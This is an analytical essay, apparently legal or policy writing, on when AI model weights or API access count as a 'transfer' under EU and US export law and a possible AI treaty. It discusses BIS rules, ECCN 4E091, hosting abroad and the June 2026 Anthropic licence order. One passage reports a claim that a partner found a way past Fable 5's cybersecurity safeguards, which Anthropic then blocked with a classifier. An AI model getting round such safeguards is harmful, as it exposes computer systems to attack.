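Export laws deal with software and knowledge more directly than arms treaties do. The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 covers dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Its definition of export covers goods leaving the EU's customs territory and the electronic transmission of software or technology to a destination outside it. Transmission includes "making available in an electronic form" the software or technology to people outside that territory.

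Suppose a French company stores controlled source code on a server in Lyon and gives an engineer in Brazil a working login. On the ordinary meaning of these words, the company has exported the code as soon as the engineer can open it, even if she never does. The definition depends on the recipient's location, not her nationality, so it would not cover her reading the same code in the Lyon office.

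The thing made available has to be the software or technology itself. The definition does not settle whether this condition is met if the Brazilian engineer can run the program through a web page but can't obtain a copy. One could argue that the company has made the software available, because she can use it, or that it has made only a service available. This ambiguity is a serious gap for anyone applying the definition to AI models.

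The US rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They separate several acts that everyday speech might call a transfer:

- An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner.
- A release is a disclosure of technology or source code to a foreign person. It can happen through conversation or writing, or when the person inspects an item and the inspection reveals the technology or code.
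- A deemed export is a release to a foreign person inside the United States. The rules treat it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. It does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs.
- A transfer (in-country) is a change in who uses an item, or what they use it for, within one foreign country.

Release is narrower than the EU's idea of making something available, because the foreign person has to learn something. If a visitor watches a controlled machine at work but can't tell how it was built or how it operates, nothing has been released. But release is broader in one respect, because a conversation with a foreign person in a California office can count as an export even if nothing leaves the country.

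The US rules also exclude some files that cross the border. Sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if the sender protects it with end-to-end encryption that meets a set standard and does not intentionally store it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. The file must stay encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and nobody else may have the means to decrypt it. Passing on the password or decryption key, knowing that this will release the contents, requires the same authorisation as exporting the contents.

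BIS took a similar approach to commercial licence keys, the codes that unlock software. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* reports that a December 2024 rule treats such keys as new exports of the underlying software. A vendor that emails a key can therefore export the program again, even if the customer already has a copy.

In 2009, however, BIS advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR. It reasoned that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The guidance follows from the definition of export, since the chips stay where they are.

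### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The service guidance left a gap that mattered more as demand for AI chips grew. In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The National Law Review (2026) explains that this rule did not expressly mention renting. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they appeared free to rent time on them in other countries, and data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew to supply them.

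BIS first responded with warnings and conditions. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a May 2025 policy statement about firms that supply chips or services to cloud providers. Under the statement, if a provider would use them to train AI models for companies based in China, the supplier should treat this as a warning sign of possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) made certain chip exports conditional on the buyer screening customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

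On 19 November 2026 BIS went further and published an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. According to the BIS (2026) press release, the rule is meant to bring protections on remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipment. The rule calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. It also removes a 2025 control on model weights that BIS had never enforced.

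The main provision is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. It applies in stages:

1. A person plans to export or re-export advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, or to transfer them within a foreign country.
2. That person knows that the hardware is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, computing power to restricted companies. These are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability.
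3. The access provided to restricted companies exceeds 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", at one data centre or across several that work as a single pool.
4. The person then needs a licence from BIS, which decides each application on its merits.

Total processing performance (TPP) is a standard measure of a chip's computing power:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times R \times b$$

Here $R$ is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, and $b$ is the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. The National Law Review puts Nvidia's H100 at 15,832 TPP, so 758 of these chips are enough to exceed 12 million. With Nvidia's newer B300, 223 are enough. These are small numbers of chips by the standards of frontier AI. The 12 million limit is also lower than the one in the 2025 rule that BIS has now withdrawn, which would have let a customer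 receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. However, that limit counted shipments, while the new one counts access.

Suppose a data centre in Osaka has 2,000 H100s and rents 500 to one Chinese company and 300 to another. Neither customer reaches the threshold alone, but together they have access to 12.7 million TPP. According to WilmerHale, BIS adds up the access that all restricted companies receive, so a seller who knew of both contracts would need a licence before shipping the chips.

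If the operator signs the second contract only after the chips arrive, the operator itself needs the licence. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited end use as a transfer (in-country), and WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the hardware. The chips stay in the same racks under the same owner, and the operator still decides who may use them. This meaning of "transfer" is far from either ordinary sense of the word, and BIS can use it only because the EAR already defined a transfer to include a change of use.

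Under the rule, exporters must check all this in advance. An exporter has to obtain evidence of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use until the exporter resolves the doubt.

BIS also reads the section to cover some companies that never log in to the data centre. As the law firms quote it, the section covers access provided "to or for" restricted companies. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS explains in the preamble that "for" extends to a customer from an unrestricted country who uses the computing power to train models for a restricted company, to take part in training them, or to provide models to one. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) also places this explanation in the preamble.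 Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) presents it as a requirement of the rule, which may overstate its certainty. A preamble is evidence of how the agency reads its regulation, but a court could decide that "for" has a narrower meaning.

BIS applies its regulation even when a Chinese company receives only a trained model and no computing power, as when a Singaporean firm rents 800 H100s in Osaka to train a model for it. This is close to the object reading of "indirectly" in the NPT, which covers substitutes for the weapon. BIS could adopt this reading because it wrote the regulation and could publish its own explanation with it, whereas no party to a treaty can do this for the others. The explanation still leaves open the large question of whether "providing" a model means sending the weights or could mean only selling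 access to them.

According to the National Law Review, § 744.24 does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. Under the section, a Chinese company can therefore rent computing power in Virginia that it could not rent in Osaka. The rule also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new text, images or code do not qualify.

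### Licensing the use of hardware instead of redefining export

BIS kept the existing categories of export, re-export and in-country transfer, and required a licence for them when the hardware would serve a particular end use. It did not declare that renting out a chip is an export of the chip, which let it avoid the question of whether a login transfers anything. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not define "remote access".

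BIS claims authority over these chips wherever they go, so it can still regulate the operator of a chip in Osaka years after the sale. But this method covers a model only through the chips used to train or supply it. A developer that runs its model entirely on chips in the United States does not trigger § 744.24, whoever its customers are.

BIS may also lack the power to do this. WilmerHale says the rule appears to regulate a service that non-US companies provide, as well as the export of chips, and notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its authority to remote access. Congress has not passed it. Jones Day likewise describes the rule as extending licence requirements to services that companies provide with controlled items. The objection is strongest for an operator whose chips have already arrived, because the only new event is a contract for services.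 For a seller that has not yet shipped, the rule looks much more like an ordinary export control.

BIS now maintains that its 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" in China always covered a data centre abroad if a restricted company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. It says companies that read the rule more narrowly should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about past deployments "contestable", understandably, since the companies could point to published guidance that computing capacity was a service outside the rules. The drafters of an AI treaty would risk a similar dispute between states if they relied on a word like "for" alone to settle whether remote use is covered.

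A treaty could copy the end-use method by requiring each party to license large data centres and refuse certain customers. This duty to regulate computing power would be close to the chip agreements that MIRI and Belfield propose. The parties would still have to decide when someone has transferred a model.

### Five tests for a transfer

A drafter could apply five tests from the treaties and export laws to the model itself. Some definitions combine several of these tests, which led the Mine Ban Convention's parties to disagree about its definition of transfer.

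| Test | What has to happen | Where it appears | Where it gives trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | The thing crosses a border, physically or electronically | Mine Ban Convention, as one element; US and EU definitions of export | It counts a state's shipments to its own forces abroad, and misses a sale of something already in the buyer's country |
| Title | Legal ownership passes | Mine Ban Convention, as one element; the Arms Trade Treaty's exception for arms a state still owns | It misses loans and software licences |
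| Control | Someone new gains the power to decide whether and how to use the thing | NPT Article I; Mine Ban Convention, as one element | It is hard to apply when two parties share the power, as with a dual-key weapon |
| Disclosure | Someone new learns the technology or reads the source code | US definitions of release and deemed export | It misses a person who uses a thing without learning how it works |
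| Making available | Someone new is able to obtain the thing, whether or not they do | EU definition of export | It counts access that nobody takes up, and leaves use without a copy unclear |

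## When weights have been transferred, including weights hosted abroad

The clearest case of transfer is when the recipient has a complete, readable copy of the weights. This meets the movement test because the file has moved, and the control test because the recipient can run, copy and alter it without anyone's permission. It might not meet the title test if the developer has only licensed the file.

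### A complete copy

It takes very little movement to pass on a complete copy. A model with 1 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A fast office connection carries 10 billion bits a second, so the time needed is

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^{10}} = 800 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 13 minutes. Over a home connection of 100 million bits a second it would take about 22 hours. Nothing passes through customs, and the sender still has the original.

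A government accused of such a transfer would have a poor defence if it argued that it sent only the weights, without the code that runs them, because the weights are the part that the recipient can't easily replace. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which contained the first US export control on model weights, observed that architectures and supporting code are often public, and that reverse engineering them may be much easier than training new weights.

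The recipient's lack of chips to run the model is also no defence. A state that gives away a warhead has transferred it even if the recipient has no missile, and chips are easier to obtain than missiles because they can be rented.

Sending someone a copy of the weights gives them full possession, even if the sender keeps a copy too. One could argue that this is not a "transfer" in the sense of a handover, because the developer still has everything it had before. But the purpose of a non-transfer clause is to limit how many parties hold something dangerous, and sending a copy adds one.

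### Encrypted copies and keys

If someone receives an encrypted copy of the weights without the key, a transfer has occurred under the movement test, because the file has moved, but not under the control test, because the recipient can't use the model. US export law matches the control test here, since sending a file abroad under qualifying end-to-end encryption is not an export.

The missing key may be short enough to read out over the telephone. In AES-256, a standard encryption method, it is 32 bytes long. If a developer sends the encrypted file in January and the key in June, the recipient gains the model in June, although the key contains no part of it. Under a clause that covers only the movement of weights, the transfer would date from January, or would not count at all if the encrypted file was considered harmless when it left. The sensible date is the day the recipient has both the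 file and the means to read it.

A transfer can occur even if two different people supply the file and the key. A state that passes on the key, knowing that the recipient already has the file, has completed the transfer.

A provider can also split a key so that both it and the host must agree before anyone can decrypt the file. This protects much less than the similar dual-key arrangement for nuclear weapons, which requires both parties to agree to each use. A host that can read the decrypted file can copy it, so it may need the provider's agreement only once.

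### Partial, compressed and modified copies

Suppose a developer sends 95 of a model's 100 layers. The recipient doesn't have the whole model but may be fairly close to having it, because language models often keep working, less well, without a few layers, and further training can repair some of the damage. A more useful measure than the number of missing layers is how much computing power the recipient would need to turn what it received into a model of similar ability, as a percentage of what training one from scratch would take. At 1%, the recipient has received nearly all the value of the original, while at 90% it has saved only a tenth of the computing power.

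A clause should also count partial deliveries together, including those to different companies under one owner. A sender that passes on a tenth of the weights file at a time has transferred the model by the tenth delivery, if not before.

Compression is an easier case. The usual method is quantisation, which rounds each weight so that it takes up less space. Cutting each weight from two bytes to one halves the file, and cutting it to half a byte halves it again. The rounded model is usually a little worse than the original, and almost every number in the file is different, so a definition that required an identical copy would miss it. But the recipient still gets most of the original's abilities, and the smaller file is easier to transfer, so quantisation should not excuse a transfer.

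A modified descendant is harder to classify because a developer can change a model by any amount. Light fine-tuning changes little. But if a company trains the model for months on new data, the original may account for only a small part of the final model's abilities, and at some point the descendant is better described as the company's own work. Any line between a modified copy and a new model will be somewhat arbitrary. The US control of January 2025 set a numerical threshold.

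### A worked definition: ECCN 4E091

BIS created Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, an entry on the US list of controlled items, for the "parameters" of any AI model trained with $10^{26}$ or more operations. The term covered any values a model learns in training, including its weights. The entry did not address partial copies. Read literally, it controlled even a single number from the weights file, which BIS cannot have intended.

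The operations counted were the individual calculations in the main training run and in any later training, such as fine-tuning. BIS illustrated the count with a simple model of $N$ weights. Processing one piece of training data takes about $2N$ operations, and working out how to adjust the weights takes another $4N$. Training on $D$ pieces of data therefore takes

$$6 \times N \times D$$

operations. A model that uses all of its 1 trillion weights on every token would reach $10^{26}$ after about 17 trillion tokens. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. One that used a tenth of them could train on about 167 trillion tokens before it crossed the line, although its file would be just as large.

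To decide whether the control covered a particular model, an exporter had to work through several steps:

1. Count the operations. If there were fewer than $10^{26}$, the control did not apply.
2. Check whether the developer had published the weights. If so, the control did not apply.
3. Check whether the model descended from published weights. If so, the control applied only if the additional training exceeded $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, or 25% of the benchmark figure in step 4, whichever was higher.
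4. Find the benchmark figure, which was the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. If the exporter's model had used fewer, the control did not apply.

BIS misstated the step 3 limit as $2 \times 10^{25}$ in its explanation of the rule. The regulation itself, which binds exporters, gave $2.5 \times 10^{25}$.

The phrase "whichever was higher" made the limit rise with the quality of published models. BIS knew of no published model above $10^{26}$ operations in January 2025, so the fixed figure applied. If the benchmark had later reached $2 \times 10^{26}$, the limit would have doubled to $5 \times 10^{25}$. A company could then have added $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations of private training to a published model and exported the result freely.

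Models derived from closed models got no such allowance. Fine-tuning added to the count and never reset it, so a model that had crossed the threshold stayed over it unless published models caught up. It is sensible to treat the two differently, because anyone can already download a published model and only the later work needs protection. A lightly modified closed model, however, gives the recipient something it could not otherwise get.

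The definition is weak because it measures computation instead of danger. A laboratory might take a published model and train it on secret data about pathogens using $10^{23}$ operations, a tiny fraction of the limit. The result could be much more dangerous than the original, but 4E091 would not have controlled it. BIS called computing power a reasonable proxy for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. One advantage of computing power is that a developer can know it before training ends.

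The exemption for published weights was odder, because a developer apparently needed no licence to publish a closed model to the whole world but did need one to send the same file to one company in Brazil. BIS defended the exemption by arguing that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. That may have been a reasonable policy for one government, which could revise it later. In a treaty with the NPT's wording, though, publication would be the clearest case of transfer to "any recipient whatsoever". Under the benchmark in step 4, once one developer published a model, the ban would also stop covering every weaker closed model.

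The control also covered weights produced outside the United States if the hardware used to produce them was subject to US export rules. BIS had found that many foreign developers relied on chips made directly with US technology. A Paris company that trained a model above the threshold on such chips in Marseille would have needed a US licence to send it to a Brazilian customer in São Paulo, even if the weights never entered the United States. BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. Later fine-tuning or quantisation would not have removed the licence requirement, even if done on chips outside US jurisdiction.

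A treaty could deal with the Paris company more simply if France joined, because France could control the company's exports. The treaty would provide no such control over a developer in a state that did not join. The foreign-made rule was meant to reach such developers through their suppliers.

### What happened to the control

No exporter ever had to comply with 4E091. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but compliance wasn't required until 15 May. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* reports that the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule, which it considered harmful to American innovation and diplomacy. The article also reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule in the meantime. The entry remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

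The formal rescission came on 19 November 2026, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to Holland & Knight, it removed the 4E091 entry, the rule on foreign-made weights, two exceptions to the licence requirements, and a scheme for approving data centres in advance. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) also lists the system that sorted countries into tiers. BIS kept the equivalent rule for foreign-made advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster note, but it no longer claims authority over weights simply because they were trained on advanced chips.

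Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes the rescission as largely formalising the existing position. That is true for exporters, who had already stopped preparing to comply. But until November 2026 a later administration could have revived the control by telling officials to enforce it, and now it would have to write a new rule. The list has no entry for model weights, though general US restrictions on particular recipients and uses may still apply to them.

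Nobody enforced 4E091, so no court or licensing decision ever tested its definitions. A drafter can still use them as an example of how to write a threshold, but they provide no evidence of how one works in practice.

### Copies passed through a subsidiary or a third state

Everyone agrees that "indirectly" covers a transfer through an intermediary. The word adds little to the NPT's ban on transfer to any recipient, but it would probably matter more in an AI treaty. Developers routinely give copies of their models to cloud companies and business partners, so a workable treaty would have to permit some transfers. A state could then send a model to a permitted recipient that passes it on to a forbidden one, and the treaty would need the word "indirectly" to prohibit this.

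A subsidiary can act as an intermediary without the weights crossing a border. BIS gave the example of an American cloud company that trains a large model for a foreign corporation's US subsidiary and hands over the finished weights inside the United States. BIS warned of a substantial risk that the weights would reach the foreign parent, in which case the cloud company might have helped to break the law. It told cloud companies to ask such customers whether they intended to export the model.

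BIS treated this as a warning sign, not as an export in itself. A treaty could go further and count delivery to a subsidiary as delivery to whoever controls it. A good argument for this is that a parent company can usually order its subsidiary to send the file, and 13 minutes is too short for anyone to intervene. The argument against is that many subsidiaries have real independence or work under security agreements that keep the parent out. A rule that presumed control but let the company prove otherwise would address both arguments.

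The sender's knowledge also matters. If a Japanese company receives a model lawfully and secretly sells it to a banned buyer, it would be harsh to hold the original sender's government responsible for an indirect transfer it could not have foreseen. But if that government had been told the company was a front, the handover to the company was the first step in a transfer to the buyer. For cases in between, BIS's approach of requiring the sender to make enquiries seems about right, because otherwise a sender benefits from not asking.

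### Theft and careless security

In the ordinary meaning of the word, a "transfer" is something the giver does. If spies break into a developer's network and copy the weights, the developer's state has not transferred the model, even though it has lost exclusive possession of it. The NPT offers no model for covering theft, since neither half of Article I requires a state to guard its weapons.

The general law of state responsibility leads to the same result. A state is responsible for the acts of its own officials, and of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. If any other thief on its territory steals the weights, the state can be responsible only for failing to prevent the theft, and only if it had a duty to prevent it.

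How far this protects a careless state depends on the facts. Consider three versions of the same theft:

- Officials want an ally to have the model, so they order the developer to leave a server unprotected and tell the ally where to look. This is a transfer made to look like a theft.
- Officials know from an audit that the developer's security is poor and do nothing for a year. A foreign intelligence service then takes the weights. This is negligence, and "transfer" would have to stretch a long way to cover it.
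- The developer meets every reasonable standard, and a skilled attacker succeeds anyway. Nobody has transferred the model, and nobody may be at fault.

There is a serious argument for calling the negligent case a transfer as well. From outside, it may look exactly like the staged theft, so a state that wanted to arm an ally could pass off a staged theft as negligence. The damage is also the same. BIS pointed out that once a set of weights is diverted, it is difficult to stop them from spreading worldwide.

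Stretching "transfer" to cover stolen weights would probably make the clause worse. A state would breach its central promise whenever a private company was hacked badly enough, so it would have a strong reason to conceal thefts that other governments urgently need to know about. A separate duty to secure the weights to a stated standard avoids this. Other governments could then judge a state by what it did to protect the model, without having to prove its intent.

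There is a precedent for separating the two. In Resolution 1540 (2004), the UN Security Council banned states from supporting armed groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and separately required states to account for and secure related materials. BIS also kept security out of its definition of export, but made certain security measures a condition of sending weights abroad without a licence. A company with weak protection would have lost its permission to export that way.

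A state's conduct after a theft can still amount to a transfer. If the state learns that a foreign government has an encrypted copy of the weights and then lets a company sell that government the key, it has enabled that government to use the stolen model. If the treaty also bans assistance, that ban might cover technical support for a stolen model.

### Five questions about weights hosted abroad

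Providers have ordinary commercial reasons to keep weights in other countries. A model answers faster when it runs near its users, and some customers must keep their data at home. BIS accepted that American developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. Whether hosting abroad transfers a model depends on who can do what with the copy, and five questions bring this out:

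- **Who owns the machines?** This is often the easiest fact to find and the least informative. BIS noted that different companies may own a data centre, guard the building, own the chips, run the digital security and use the computing power.
- **Who holds the decryption keys?** An encrypted disk is useless without them. The holder's location matters as well, because a court or police force can put pressure on anyone within its reach.
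- **Who can copy the readable weights?** To run a model, a server normally has to decrypt the weights and load them into memory. An administrator with full access to that server may be able to copy them from there, whoever holds the keys.
- **Who can switch the model off?** A provider that can stop the model from a distance still has some control. The host can nearly always stop it too, by cutting the power, but this gives it only a veto.
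- **What happens if the host state seizes the site?** The other answers describe a normal day. This one shows what the host could take for itself if relations broke down.

The copying question is the most important because copying can be irreversible. A provider can replace a key or end a contract, but it can't retrieve a copy it doesn't know about. If the host can in practice copy the readable weights, it effectively has the model, even if it has promised not to copy them. In 1966, the US negotiators of the NPT likewise defined control of nuclear weapons by ability as well as by legal right.

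Seizure needs more careful thought than it usually gets in contracts. Soldiers who take a building get encrypted disks if the servers are off, but if the servers are running, they may get a working model and might be able to copy the weights from memory before anyone reacts. A host state can also act quietly, using a court order to make the provider's local staff hand over keys. Staff who live in the country may have little choice, so keys are much less secure in a local office than abroad.

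A seizure is closer to theft than to transfer, because the host takes the model rather than receiving it from the provider's state. The provider's state is less innocent if it agreed to the seizure in advance. An agreement that lets the host take over the servers in an emergency resembles the wartime handover of nuclear bombs that the United States contemplated in 1967.

### What confidential computing protects

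Confidential computing means running a program inside a secure enclave or a similar protected area of a chip. For a hosted model, it works roughly as follows:

1. The provider sends the weights to the foreign server in encrypted form.
2. The server starts the provider's software in a protected area of the chip, which the machine's administrators cannot read.
3. The chip produces a signed report that identifies the software it is running. It signs with a secret that the manufacturer built into it.
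4. The provider checks the signature and the software. If both are correct, it sends the decryption key straight to the protected area.
5. The chip decrypts the weights there and runs the model. Administrators see only encrypted data going in and out.

This protects well against a curious administrator or a hacker who has taken over the rest of the machine. The provider can also issue keys that expire, so the model stops unless the provider keeps renewing them.

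Confidential computing is weakest against someone who owns the machine and has plenty of time. They can open the case, attach equipment to the memory or measure the chip's power use for clues to its secrets. Researchers have repeatedly broken protections of this kind, and a government that hosts the servers has the time, money and physical access to attempt the same.

The protection can also fail without anyone breaking the chip. The provider's approved software might contain a bug that leaks the weights, or the manufacturer, or a state with power over it, might sign a false report. Even a perfect enclave protects only the weights file, so the host can still use the model for anything the provider allows and keep all of its outputs.

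A treaty should therefore treat confidential computing as evidence about who controls the weights, not as a guarantee. The host has no readable copy while the protection holds, but if someone breaks it, the host may acquire one without the provider knowing. A drafter could reasonably accept confidential computing for a commercial data centre in a friendly state and reject it where the host government owns the data centre and badly wants the model.

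### Applying the questions to three arrangements

Three invented arrangements show how the answers can combine. In each, an American developer supplies a frontier model to users in another state.

In the foreign cloud region, the developer gives its model to an American cloud company, which runs it in its own data centre in Germany. In the national deployment, a company owned by the host government operates the servers for that government's ministries, while the developer keeps the keys abroad and relies on confidential computing. In the disconnected installation, a defence ministry runs the model in a facility with no outside connection and receives updates on a disk.

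| Question | Foreign cloud region | National deployment | Disconnected installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machines? | The cloud company | The state-owned company | The ministry |
| Who holds the keys? | The cloud company, in the United States | The developer, outside the host state | The ministry, on site |
| Who can copy readable weights? | The cloud company's administrators | Nobody, unless the protection fails | The ministry's administrators |
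| Who can switch the model off? | The cloud company; the host state by cutting power | The developer, by withholding keys; the host by cutting power | Only the ministry |
| What would seizure give the host state? | Encrypted disks, and perhaps readable weights from running servers | Encrypted disks, and a working model until the keys expire | Nothing it does not already have |
| Has the host state received the model? | No | Not while the protection holds | Yes |

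The disconnected installation is a transfer, even if the contract calls it a licence. The contract may forbid copying and end after three years, but the developer has no way to enforce either term. Software that stops on a set date is not much help, because the ministry controls the machine's clock and has years to study the program. The installation would avoid being a transfer only if the developer's own staff guarded the servers and kept the keys, much as American personnel keep custody of the US nuclear bombs stationed in Europe. Few defence ministries would accept that, since they usually want a disconnected system so that no foreigner can switch it off.

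The national deployment is the hardest to judge. The host owns the servers and might defeat the protection, but normally it can use the model only while the developer agrees. This is probably not yet a transfer. It could become one without any new shipment if the developer gave the keys to its local partner, perhaps in response to a complaint about reliability.

In the cloud region example, the developer has already given the cloud company a readable copy of the weights inside the United States. Under a clause that bans transfer to "any recipient whatsoever", that domestic handover alone might be a breach, although it is one of the most common ways to sell access to a model. The NPT's drafters had no reason to exempt private companies, but an AI treaty would have to exempt some of them or limit the ban to recipients outside the state's jurisdiction.

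### When movement and control give opposite answers

The disconnected installation is a transfer under both the movement test and the control test, because the file went abroad and the ministry controls it. The copy in the cloud region also crossed the border, so it counts as a transfer under the movement test. Under the control test, it has not been transferred to any foreign party, because an American company still decides what happens to it.

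A foreign government can also gain control of a model without the weights moving. Suppose the weights stay on a server in Virginia, but the developer gives the government the keys and full administrative rights. The government can then decide who uses the model, remove its safeguards and shut the developer out. Under the movement test, this is not a transfer, even though the government has as much power over that copy as if the server were on its own territory. It would lose this power if US authorities cut off the server, but it could download the weights before they did.

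BIS combined the two tests in its 2025 control. Moving controlled weights abroad was an export, even if a company sent them to its own servers in Kenya. BIS then looked at who would have them. A company with its headquarters and ultimate parent in the United States, or in one of 18 listed partners such as Japan and Germany, could use an exception to the licence requirement if it took the specified security measures. The exception did not cover servers in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo. A Kenyan company would have needed a licence for the same weights in Kenya, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial.

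The location of a company's headquarters is only a rough guide to who controls the weights. An American company can give its encryption keys to a host government, and a Kenyan company can run servers whose contents it cannot read. But a regulator can look up headquarters in a register, while it may have to inspect the servers to find out who can copy the weights.

The control test is better for judging whether a model has spread. A ban based on movement alone would forbid hosting weights in most foreign data centres, including those where the host gains almost nothing, but would not cover a foreign government with full rights over a server in Virginia. Movement is still worth recording because the host state could seize any copy held on its territory. A treaty could require states to report copies held abroad without treating each one as a transfer.

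## When API or fine-tuning access might be a transfer

A customer with API access has no copy of the weights to run and no key to misuse. Such access is a transfer only if it gives the customer enough power over the model to control it, or if the clause defines transfer to include use.

The US Commerce Department came close to the second position in June 2026. For 18 days it required a licence before any foreign person could use two American models, although almost all of those people could only send requests to the models.

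### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic, a US developer, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic let only a small number of partners use it, to defend computer systems.

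On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg obtained the letter, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick required a licence for any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model, to any country or to any foreign person anywhere. He included deemed exports, so the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff.

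This was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for something the general rules allow without one. BIS had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second allows licence requirements where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the order badly because the ban covers every foreign person, including Canadians with no link to military intelligence.

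Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and within hours switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

The government and the company gave different accounts of why this happened. Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards. By his account, described in law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told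 a House committee that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic maintained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws. After the order, it tested other models and reported that several less capable ones could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the one piece of attack code that Fable had produced. Anthropic ran these tests itself, in response to a claim against its own product. But the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is more accurate.

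On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. On 30 June Lutnick announced that the controls on both models "are withdrawn", in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

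Meanwhile, a customer had sued. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, has Canadian developers working from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, saying that losing Fable 5 threatened its existence (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It argued that no statute gave the department the power to issue the order. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, thought Legion's most consequential argument was the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise agency actions of great economic and political importance.

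Legion dropped its claims soon after the government withdrew the order, so the court never ruled (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). The department's view that it could license access to a model is therefore untested.

### Is using a model an export of it?

The published extracts from the first letter refer to exporting and releasing the models but do not explain why typing a question to a model would count as receiving it. The second letter shows the department's view more clearly, because Lutnick evidently regarded giving access as a form of export. He wrote that he would permit trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5, and then lifted the requirement for a licence to "export" the model to them, according to the extracts in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

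*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, makes the fullest argument against this view. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, but a Fable user sends a prompt and gets back text, and never sees the weights, architecture or code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

According to the essay, the government would point to the risk of distillation. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted its models' abilities this way. The essay responds that BIS has already faced a similar problem with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from compiled object code, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. It concludes that access to a model likewise shouldn't count as a release merely because laborious extraction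 is possible.

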